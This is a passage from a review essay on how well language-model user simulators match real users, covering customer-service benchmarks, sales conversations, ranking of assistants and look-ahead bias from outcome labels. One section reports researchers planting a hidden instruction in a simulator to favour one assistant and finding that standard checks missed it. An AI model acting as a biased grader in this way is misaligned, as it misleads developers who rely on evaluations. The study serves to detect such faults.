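The assistant succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with American participants and 50 percent of the time with simulated customers. These overall averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When tasks are grouped by the assistant's success rate with simulated customers, the average gap is 15.1 points. The assistant succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, but with only 39.0 percent on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent.

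Some of the first gap may come from how the tasks were chosen. A task with a true success rate of 31 percent has about a 16 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably looked impossible through bad luck. Rerunning the simulation on the chosen tasks would show how many. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second gap. Simulated success averaged 68 percent over all 115 shopping tasks, so we would expect tasks that happened to score 60 percent to do slightly better, rather than much worse, on a second try.

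The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. For white speakers of Standard American English, the assistant's success rate was 50.6 percent and the calibration error was 11.7 points. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, success fell to 39.4 percent and the error rose to 20.3 points. The study recruited only these two combinations of race and dialect, so it can't separate the effect of race from that of dialect. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for the white American group, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

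A developer who reads failed simulations could also fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9 percent of the simulated failures and 24.5 percent of the real ones. Real customers were more often responsible, for example because they misunderstood the instructions or only partly followed them. An assistant that gets better at carrying out clear requests might still be bad at helping someone who explains a problem poorly.

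### Models trained to write as users

In both studies, researchers paid people to play a part. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, instead used WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people using it for their own purposes. They sampled 5,000 conversations on coding and writing tasks, had a language model extract each user's goal, and gave that goal to 24 simulators.

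Another model then described how each real and simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers and provided background. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and the participants picked out the odd one 86.7 percent of the time. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated distributions, which is zero when the two are identical.

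| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained to simulate people) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to simulate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another. A mixture of two simulators with complementary behaviour was closer to real users than either simulator alone, so each probably missed kinds of users that the other captured.

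Some of the remaining gap may come from the assistants, because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users talked to a Qwen model. The two models' different answers could have put even a perfect simulator in different clusters from the real users.

UserLM-8b, the larger of the two user models from Naous and colleagues, did better than general-purpose models on writing and worse than the best of them on coding, but its training data also came from WildChat and overlapped with the test data. Its developers ran a fairer test on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people wrote. UserLM-8b scored 7.42, and an ordinary Llama assistant of the same size scored 36.29. UserLM-8b's opening messages were also about as varied as real users', while GPT-4o's were more repetitive.

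The model does badly on Zhou and colleagues' index, scoring 62.0 compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and 10.6 percent of its messages contained expressions of certainty, compared with 1.0 percent of people's messages.

These findings are easier to reconcile if writing realistically and following instructions are different skills. UserLM-8b learned from one-sentence goals, whereas a τ-bench customer has to remember specific items, conditions and second choices throughout a conversation. A small model could imitate someone who wants help with code well but still lose track of a complicated order. Similarly, HumanLM-opinion had the lowest score of the 31 simulators on Zhou's index, 46.9, but was about as close to real coders as the best general-purpose models in Mehri's test.

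The disagreement also affects how much we should trust an assistant's test scores. When Naous and colleagues switched the simulated user from GPT-4o to UserLM-8b, GPT-4o's score as the assistant on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. They consider the lower score more realistic. But a simulated user that wrote nonsense would lower the score further, so a fall alone isn't evidence of realism. In Zhou's study, the assistant had a lower success rate with all four trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attributed to trouble following complex instructions. The true score for coding and maths could therefore lie between the two, and real people would have to work on the same problems to find it.

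### Customers who can walk away

A test that tells people to play a customer returning an air purifier can't measure whether a real customer would lose interest, because the participants will try to return it as instructed. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of the conversations ended in a verified payment.

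Chen gave the simulator a parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, asked it for the parent's next message, and compared that with what the parent had actually written. Chen then discarded the simulated message. If the simulated parent had held a whole conversation, the sales agent would soon have been responding to different messages, which would have made the comparison difficult. The main test made this comparison about 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through 374 conversations, roughly half of them with eventual buyers.

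A version of Claude played the parents. A language model classified the simulated parent's message and the real parent's message on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). Chen subtracted the real parent's step from the simulated parent's, so a positive result means the simulated parent showed more interest than the real one.

| | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
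|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

On average, the simulator overstated interest by 0.40 steps for people who didn't buy and by 0.09 steps for people who did. The share of non-buyers in the "deciding" step was 4.3 percent among both real and simulated users, so the simulator didn't invent purchases. It mostly replaced refusals with deliberation, as when a real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?"

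The simulator matched buyers closely on average partly because its errors offset each other. It overestimated their interest by 0.20 steps early in the conversation and 0.28 in the middle, then underestimated it by 0.20 near the end. For non-buyers, the error grew from 0.25 to 0.50 steps as the conversation went on.

Chen then told the simulator that parents may be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to answer. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 steps, but simulated buyers became 0.19 steps too reluctant, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator showed less interest but still could not tell which parents should be less interested. The proposed cause is instruction tuning, which gives a model few examples of people losing interest.

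The remaining gap may also arise because a conversation doesn't always reveal what a person will do next. Suppose 100 parents have had the same conversation so far. Fifty are about to write "busy" and will never buy, and the other fifty are about to ask the price and will buy. Even the best possible simulator, given only that conversation, can't tell them apart, so it will write "busy" half the time for every parent. If we later group the parents by whether they bought, the simulator will look too interested for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers.

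The simulator with permission to disengage shows the same pattern. Non-buyers made up 72 percent of all conversations and buyers 28 percent. Weighted by those shares, this simulator's average error is only about 0.02 steps, compared with 0.31 for the original simulator. The permission may therefore have fixed more of the problem than Chen thinks. A fairer test would group parents by how likely they seemed to buy, judging only from the conversation so far, and compare simulated and real interest within each group.

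The original simulator's overstatement of parents' interest is harder to dismiss, and Chen found a similar error when DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulated the parents. But this is one author's study of one service at one firm, and no human checked the model's classification of the messages. Parents elsewhere might refuse in different ways, and customers choosing a phone contract might also behave differently.

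### Does the better assistant still come out ahead?

A developer choosing between two assistants doesn't need to know exactly how well each will do with people, only which will do better. Let r be an assistant's score with real users and b the simulator's error for that assistant. For assistants A and B,

simulated difference = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the error is the same for both assistants, the second bracket is zero and the simulation gives the right difference between them. If the error depends on the assistant, the simulation can rank them in the wrong order. In this example, which uses invented numbers, assistant A asks customers what they want and assistant B tries to sell them something.

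| | Satisfied real users | Simulator with a constant error | Simulator with an error that depends on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| Assistant B | 55% | 67% | 71% |

The first simulator overestimates both assistants by 12 points but correctly ranks A above B. The second is slightly more accurate on average, with errors of 6 and 16 points, but it leads the developer to choose B.

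Chen found evidence that the simulation's error depends on what the assistant does. After a sales pitch, 45.3 percent of real parents were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2 percent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. Comparing assistants on a simulation like this would favour those that pitch more often, and training an assistant on the simulated replies could teach it to pitch more.

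The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulators rank assistants correctly, because their human participants all used the same assistant. *SimulatorArena* (2025) introduced a way to test this for maths tutoring and document writing, by comparing assistants' ratings in conversations with simulated users and with people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) later tested that simulator and five others. It ranked nine assistants by how often users accepted, corrected or rejected their work on projects such as apps, games and designs. The human ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per assistant, and the simulators replayed 351 other sessions.

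The simulator from SimulatorArena, running on GPT-5-mini, agreed best with the human ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine assistants make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the simulator ordered 30 correctly and 6 incorrectly. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users' behaviour as a group more closely, scoring 87 against 79, but its τ was only 0.44, or 26 pairs correct and 10 incorrect. With so few assistants, a difference of four pairs could be chance, but these results don't support the idea that the most realistic simulator also ranks assistants most accurately.

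One pair of transcripts shows that a simulated user can be believable but still judge an assistant's work badly. The simulated user asked two assistants for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. One assistant made the image files, while the other only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which helped the assistant that had done less.

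Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether existing checks could detect such problems. They planted ten faults in a simulator, including an instruction to favour one assistant by excusing its errors and praising its work. None of four earlier sets of checks detected the favouritism. The behavioural part of the index from the τ-bench study detected none of the ten faults, and some combined scores from other checks even rose when simulated users approved broken work. Comparing the simulated ranking with the human one revealed the favouritism. Reading the transcripts would probably not have helped, because human raters shown a normal and a faulty conversation side by side identified the faulty one only 56 percent of the time, with half credit for answering "unsure".

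Using several simulators can expose some biases. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants help people manage emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users, and each gave a higher score to its own model. Without those scores, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other but only 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by people, so the simulators probably shared some errors. A developer who saw only the simulators' agreement would be too confident in the ranking.

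Rankings seem more stable than scores when only the simulator changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes tests of four assistants on a successor to τ-bench with three simulated customers. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer raised one assistant's score on shopping tasks from 57.0 to 80.7 percent. The order of all four assistants stayed the same on telecom tasks, and the same assistant came first on shopping tasks with every simulator, although once by only 0.2 points. No people took part, so these results can't show which assistant people would have preferred.

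A grading fault can also affect some assistants more than others. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, on one τ-bench leaderboard, the grading program ran in 98 percent of conversations with one type of assistant and only 51 percent with another. The second type often sent a closing message and left before the simulated customer could reply, so nothing triggered the grader. A more realistic simulated customer wouldn't have fixed this. Correcting the fault helped the second type with all nine underlying models and reversed the order of the two types for one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

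## Experiments that change the assistant a simulated user talks to

A simulator that closely matches how people behave with the assistant in the logged conversations may not match how they behave with a new one. Counterfactual validation can check this by comparing the simulator with people who talked to the new assistant. Two papers from overlapping teams at Google have done this, and at first sight their results conflict.

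### A good and a bad shopping assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes in a chat window, collecting 4,146 conversations. For each task, the team randomly assigned the participant to a good assistant (80 percent of the time) or a deliberately bad one (20 percent). Both assistants answered with a short message and up to 12 products. The bad one was told to misread a keyword slightly, dwell on the least important requirement and add "fun facts", and it searched the catalogue using only part of the information about each product. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and marked how they had felt at every turn. They reported less satisfaction with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.23 against 0.38) and more frustration (0.16 against 0.06).

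The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which described how a shopper's mood might change and how briefly real users write. The second also retrieved the three most similar human conversations at each turn as examples. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on human conversations. In the main test, the second and third simulators used only human conversations with the good assistant, but all three talked to the bad one.

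The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for some of the 11 measures. The statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for people and simulated users. For example, a value of 0.872 for turns means that after a certain number of turns, the shares of people and simulated users who had finished differed by 87 percentage points.

| Distance from people who used the bad assistant | Prompt only | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuned |
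|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written by the user | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

The simulator with retrieved examples was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 9. Both also shifted in the same direction as people: they showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. In the reverse test, a simulator with examples from the bad assistant talked to the good one, and it beat the prompted simulator on 9 measures. (The paper's text says that retrieved examples generalised better than fine-tuning on 8 of 11 measures, but its own table shows the opposite.)

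A small distance isn't always evidence that a simulator adapted, because on some measures people hardly changed. Shoppers looking for footwear averaged 3.59 turns with the good assistant and 3.57 with the bad one, so a simulator that behaved the same with both assistants could have matched both averages. Sentiment is a better test, because the share of footwear conversations with negative sentiment rose from 4.7 percent with the good assistant to 14.0 percent with the bad one.

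The team also fine-tuned a simulator on data that included the bad assistant's conversations. With the bad assistant, this simulator was further from people than the one trained without them, at 0.673 for turns and 0.443 for stating a preference. This result is harder to explain, because training on the right condition should have helped. Differences of this size may therefore be partly due to chance in training, and repeating the fine-tuning several times would show how much.

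The frustration scores come from a language model that read the transcripts. They agreed only weakly with what participants said they had felt (Kendall's τ = 0.168), and human readers' scores did no better (0.12). The model agreed much more with those readers (0.485). So the simulated shoppers came to sound frustrated, as real ones did, but many real shoppers were frustrated without sounding it.

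### Easy to recognise

The simulated shoppers were still easy to tell from real ones. Meshi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model to distinguish them, and it was right 99 percent of the time. On average, it gave simulated conversations a 0.4 percent chance of being human. Even a program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92 percent of the time. The fine-tuned simulator had fewer obvious giveaways than the prompted one. A classifier trained to spot the prompted simulator's conversations caught only 4 percent of the fine-tuned simulator's.

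Simulators have since become more natural. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to play users, passed a naturalness test 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol, the best prompted assistant.

A developer can tolerate a simulated user's artificial vocabulary if the simulated user still objects to the right things. But the assistant may answer a tidy request better than an untidy one, which would make the simulated conversation easier from the first message. The excess cooperation of simulated customers has a similar effect.

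### How a label reveals the ending

Meshi and colleagues didn't try to control what kind of customer their simulators played, but developers often want to, for instance to see how an assistant handles someone who is angry. To do this, they commonly collect conversations with the logged assistant, have a language model read each one to the end and label the user, and then fine-tune a simulator to write the user's messages given the label. To test a new assistant, they ask the simulator for a "frustrated" user.

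Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that such a label can describe the assistant as much as the user. If a user became frustrated because the logged assistant gave useless answers, a simulator given the label at the start will write angry messages even when the new assistant answers perfectly. They call this look-ahead bias, because the label carries information about the end of the conversation back to its beginning. The description given to DoorDash's simulator, "polite, detail-oriented, frustrated", could have the same flaw if the old chatbot caused the frustration.

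Their example has a shop with two items. When the assistant recommends item 0, 20 percent of customers buy, and when it recommends item 1, 80 percent do. The logged assistant tries both equally, so half of its customers buy:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

An annotator labels each conversation "purchase" or "no purchase", and a simulator learns to play customers with each label. It also learns that the two labels are equally common. A developer then tests a new assistant that always recommends item 1. With this assistant, real customers would buy 80 percent of the time. But the simulator draws "purchase" half of the time, before the assistant has recommended anything, and the simulated customer then acts according to the label, so the developer measures a purchase rate of 50 percent.

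| Assistant | Real customers who buy | Simulated customers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| Logged: recommends each item half of the time | 50% | 50% |
| New: always recommends item 1 | 80% | 50% |
| New: always recommends item 0 | 20% | 50% |

The last row extends the example to a worse assistant. The simulation predicts the same sales for all three assistants, so it can't rank them. A developer who validated it on the logged assistant's sales would still find a perfect match. The developer would notice the flaw only by looking at the items separately, because simulated customers buy each one half of the time.

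### The two theorems

The first theorem gives the size of the bias. Let τ be a whole conversation, hₜ₋₁ the conversation before turn t, uₜ the user's message, aₜ the assistant's reply, and ẑ the label. P_log stands for probabilities with the logged assistant. Then for any assistant,

P_sim(τ) / P_real(τ) = E[ ∏ₜ P_log(ẑ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / P_log(ẑ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average, E, is over the labels that an annotator might give to τ. Each fraction compares how likely the label was just before the assistant's reply with how likely it was just after. If the reply made no difference to the label, the fraction is 1 and adds no bias. In the shop, a recommendation of item 1 raises the chance of a purchase from 50 to 80 percent, so the fraction is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the simulation produces only 62.5 percent as many purchases of item 1 as it should. The right-hand side contains nothing about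 the new assistant. Only the logged assistant's behaviour determines the correction that a given conversation would need.

The second theorem concerns what happens as conversations get longer. Suppose a developer asks for conversations with a given label. At each turn, let

ρₜ = P_new(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, ẑ) / P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, ẑ)

This compares how often real users with that label would write a message to the new assistant with how often the simulated ones do. Multiplying the ratios over T turns gives W, the weight that a simulated conversation would need in order to represent real ones correctly. If the variance of ρₜ is at least η at every turn, then

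Var(W) ≥ (1 + η)ᵀ − 1

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a one-turn example in which customers ask for A or B equally often. The assistant in the logs succeeds on every request for A and half the requests for B, so requests for A make up two thirds of its successful conversations. A stricter new assistant succeeds on 50 percent of requests for A and 10 percent of requests for B, so requests for A make up five sixths of its successes. A simulator trained on the first assistant's conversations will produce too few requests for A when a developer asks it for successful conversations with the second. Here ρ is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, and its variance is 0.125.

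If every turn added that much, the variance of W would be at least 0.8 after 5 turns and 9.5 after 20. By a common rule of thumb, an evaluation with 1,000 simulated conversations would be about as precise at 20 turns as one with 95 correctly drawn conversations, because a few conversations would have most of the total weight. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this controllability collapse. It would affect even a simulator that had learned the logged data perfectly.

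Their claim that any change of assistant guarantees such growth is too strong. If the new assistant differs only in ways irrelevant to the label, ρ stays at 1. The growth also slows if the outcome becomes clear early in the conversation, because later messages then add little information about the label. The theorem describes what happens if the mismatch continues at every turn, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

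### Four assistants the simulators had never met

For these experiments, the team expanded the shopping data with conversations about footwear between people and ten more assistants, each with its own style. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and left four others out of training. The Efficient Matchmaker had to use fewer than 40 words and no pleasantries. The Domain Expert was dry and technical, the Empathetic Listener began by validating the customer's feelings, and the Enthusiastic Rambler digressed into personal anecdotes.

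The first three columns below are for the Efficient Matchmaker, which caused the most trouble. The last column covers all four assistants and shows how much total word count varied between conversations of six or more turns, relative to people.

| | Words per turn | Negative sentiment | Gradual refinement of the request | Variance relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% | 1.00 |
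| Label for the whole conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% | 7.19 |
| The same, plus the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% | 2.14 |
| State updated every turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% | 1.44 |
| The same, plus the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% | 1.07 |

The standard simulator, which used a label for the whole conversation, wrote more than twice as much as people and sounded negative more than twice as often. Its excess variance grew with conversation length, from 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations to 4.89 times in five-turn ones. It was 7.19 times the human figure in the longest conversations, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.18 to 16.27.

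Word counts are only a stand-in for W, so the team also estimated W's variance directly, using classifiers that predicted the label from an unfinished conversation. After five turns, the variance was 5.14 for the standard simulator and 0.05 for the best one. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in place of Gemini 2.5, the figures were 3.81 and 0.11. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, but a stronger model with the same labels wouldn't remove the bias, because the theorems don't depend on the model's quality.

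Real users wrote 11.3 to 12.4 words per turn with each of the four new assistants, compared with an average of 11.7 over the nine training assistants. A forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right about message length. The standard simulator was wrong on this measure because it simulated a reaction that real users didn't have. The answer-checking example shows the opposite error, in which simulated users keep a habit that real users drop.

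Refinement is a harder test, because people refined their requests in 31.7 percent of conversations with the Domain Expert but 43.0 percent with the Rambler. Predicting the training average of 30.1 percent for every assistant would have been off by up to 12.9 points. The best simulator came within half a point of the actual rate for all four assistants.

That match is surprisingly good. The human percentages come from about 300 conversations per assistant and have margins of error of 2 to 5 points, so a second group of real users would usually differ from the first by more than half a point. Yet the best simulator was within half a point on all 16 comparisons (four behaviours with four assistants), which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The close agreement is even more surprising because the simulated users talked to a model trained to imitate the assistants. The result needs repeating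 with new assistants and new participants before anyone relies on it, but the advantage over the standard simulator is large enough that a repeat would probably find it too.

### Three ways to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to use only facts that were fixed before the conversation began, such as the user's age, goal or expertise. The assistant can't have caused these, so every fraction in the first theorem equals 1. Tennenholtz and colleagues had a language model infer a "cognitive profile" from each complete conversation, so traits such as needing step-by-step help could still partly reflect how the assistant had explained things. Asking users for these facts before the conversation would be safer than inferring them afterwards.

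Another remedy replaces the fixed label with a state that changes. Before each message, the simulator writes a short note on the user's mood, mental effort and intention, based only on the conversation so far. A user can start calm and become annoyed, but only after the assistant has done something annoying. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the simulator rates the assistant's last reply before answering it.

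The team tested both remedies on WildChat, the collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| | People | No label | Scenario label | Profile | State updated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 5.19 | 4.78 |
| Words per turn | 113.3 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 95.1 | 109.5 |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Gradual refinement | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 30.2% |
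| Task left unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 76.8% |

The scenario label, a summary of the whole conversation, made conversations much too long. It also doubled the share of very detailed requests, as we would expect if the simulator knew from the start what the user would eventually ask for. Updating the state every turn largely corrected the length, but the share of very detailed requests was still nearly twice as high as among people, and this simulator was the least accurate of the four on unresolved tasks. The paper nevertheless says that updating the state "resolves these distortions". The simulator without any label did best on detail and refinement.

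The third remedy keeps the label and also gives the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so that it can learn what "frustrated" means with different assistants. With the Efficient Matchmaker, this alone cut the average message from 25.4 words to 13.2. If the instructions are secret, a developer can instead give the simulator a short description of the assistant's observed behaviour.

The instructions also helped the simulator that updated its state every turn, raising its figure for refinement with the Matchmaker from 24.8 to 40.9 percent, almost the human figure. In theory the instructions should add nothing, because the participants never saw them and that simulator has no label to correct. The likely explanation is that the simulator hadn't fully learned how people react to an assistant's messages, and the instructions helped it predict those reactions. A developer may therefore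 need to combine the remedies even where one should be enough in theory.

Updating the state every turn takes away the control developers wanted, since they can no longer ask for an angry user. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest specifying a starting mood and a rule for how it changes. They prove that this avoids both problems if the simulator has learned users' behaviour correctly. In a test with 500 simulated conversations per assistant, they compared the label "ends frustrated" with an average profile and an impatient one.

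| Conversations with frustration | Real users | "Ends frustrated" | Average profile | Impatient profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Efficient Matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic Rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic Listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the outcome label, every assistant looks equally infuriating. With the impatient profile, the simulated user's frustration varies by assistant, which is much more useful, but the study has no figures for impatient people to compare it with. One result seems doubtful because, under the profile, misunderstandings and long-windedness should make the user lose patience, yet the Rambler, which had to write at least six sentences at a time, caused less than half as much frustration as the Matchmaker.

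### Why the two papers differ

The simulators in the first paper did fairly well with an unfamiliar assistant, while the standard simulator in the second did badly. Most of the difference is probably due to labels that describe the user or the outcome. Meshi and colleagues used no such labels. They fine-tuned their simulator to predict the next message from only the conversation so far, so it had no information about how the conversation would end. The second paper shows what can happen when a developer adds labels to control the simulator.

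The tests on the four unseen assistants don't include a simulator without labels, which would show how much of the damage came from the label and how much from the change of assistant. For now, a developer who only needs a typical mix of users has good reason to leave outcome labels out.

### Turning objections into rules

A developer may have recordings of particular people using one assistant and want to know how they would have treated another. Sending their old messages again doesn't work, because a complaint about a mistake makes no sense if the new assistant hasn't made it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this problem for coding agents, which are assistants that write and change software. Language models extract from each recorded session what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. If a user objected when the original agent saved its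 changes too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also saves too early. As with an impatience profile, the simulated user follows a rule for reacting instead of a record of what happened.

They tested the method on 89 real sessions. For each session, one agent was told to repeat the actions the user had objected to, and another was told to avoid them. The second agent should do better, meaning it achieves more goals and needs fewer messages from the user. With the new simulator, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the second agent won 66.3 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulator designs, it won 50.6 to 55.6 percent, which is not clearly better than chance. One of those designs chose when to send the user's recorded messages. In 96 percent of its replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, mostly because no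 recorded message fitted the new situation.

The simulator carried old objections over to a new agent, but no real user replied to the altered agents, so the experiment can't show that people would have reacted the same way. The simulated user also ignores anything the recording has no evidence about. If a new agent fills the code with pointless comments and the old one never did, the simulated user won't complain. A test like this could therefore favour a new agent with faults the old one didn't have.

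Some indirect evidence suggests that the method ranks agents sensibly. Kim and colleagues used it to rank five models, and the result agreed with a ranking from real users' sessions on 9 of the 10 pairs, though five models are too few to show much. In a separate study, 16 developers read replays of their own sessions and said 49 percent of the simulated replies sounded like them and 13 percent did not.

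### Expectations from outside the conversation

The theorems and remedies in *Controllable User Simulation* assume that a real user's next message depends only on the conversation so far, so its distribution, P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁), is the same for every assistant. Under this assumption, users can react to a better assistant only after they have seen it do something better.

This assumption excludes much of what concerned Lucas. People also respond to an assistant's reputation, its price, a friend's advice and what the assistant did last week. The effect is clearest at the first message, when there is no conversation yet, so the model must predict the same behaviour for every assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 customers open by asking for a human because the old assistant was known to be useless. The company releases a better one, customers hear about it, and only 15 do.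 A simulator that satisfies the assumption still predicts 40, however well it has learned from the old conversations.

The proofs also depend on this assumption. They cancel the term P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁), which is valid only if that term is the same for the logged assistant and the new one. If the new assistant's reputation changes the term, the simulator still models the wrong users even after the label's bias is removed.

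The shopping experiments couldn't detect this problem because participants didn't know in advance which assistant they would get. That is good design because it isolates the effect of the assistant's messages, but a real launch comes with announcements and reviews, which can shape what users expect. The first remedy allows a developer to add these expectations to the simulated user's starting state. But someone would have to estimate what people will expect of an unreleased assistant, and conversations with the old one don't contain that information.

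There is evidence that people bring different expectations to an AI system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy before seeing any of its results. Each additional unit on a measure of trust in automation was associated with an estimate 8.43 points higher on a 100-point scale. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which 520 people discussed a personal decision with a language model. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed it was a person, and the two groups wrote different kinds of messages. Expectations may not fully explain this difference, because the researchers had told the model to act like a human participant when talking to the second group, so its replies probably differed too.

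ConvApparel's data could provide another test of the assumption. Participants did several shopping tasks, each with a randomly chosen assistant, so some used the bad assistant before the good one. If these participants began their next conversation differently from people who had used only the good one, the assumption would fail even within a single study.

### Users who change over weeks

Experience also changes how people use an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice every day for five days. Some used a model with a memory of earlier sessions or survey information about them, and others used one with neither. Over the five days, people's ratings of the model's competence, its usefulness and their closeness to it changed, and repeated use accounted for more of this than personalisation did. In a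 month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people's rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent, and they questioned it less.

In a sample of Claude conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users were more likely to work through several versions with the model and less likely to hand it a whole task. After adjustment for task, model, country and other factors, their conversations also succeeded about 4 percentage points more often. Learning may not explain these differences, since early users were probably keener to begin with and those who found Claude useless have left. Still, a developer can't assume that experience simply makes people more trusting.

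None of these studies ran simulated users alongside the people. *SimulatorArena* leaves the use of simulators over several sessions to future research. *Momento* (2026) simulates a user whose goals and preferences change between sessions, but it does this to test assistants' memory, and its creators specified the user's profile and goals themselves.

Studies like the five-day one could supply the missing comparison. A researcher could give a simulator each participant's first conversation, have it play that participant for the remaining four days, and check whether it becomes more open or trusting at the same rate as the participant did.

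## Field trials and forecasts of how people react to policy

A field trial changes something in people's ordinary lives, such as a price, a wage offer or a delivery option, and records what they do. Their choices have consequences, so the trial measures how people act, which can differ from what they tell a survey. It is also the closest researchers can get to testing a new policy against a control group. Language models can now forecast the results of many such trials. The evidence for simulations of how a whole population would react to a new rule is much weaker, mainly because their builders have tested them on later dates and other places rather than on changed rules.

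### Picking the right result

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) collected 276 field experiments that leading economics journals published between 2000 and 2024, on subjects such as hiring discrimination and incentives for pupils. Claude 3 Opus summarised each experiment's set-up and extracted its conclusions, 1,261 in all. For each conclusion, it also wrote a reversed version and a version with no relationship. If the conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that they increase it and that they are unrelated to it. A GPT model then read the set-up and picked one of the three versions, 20 times for each conclusion.

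| Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

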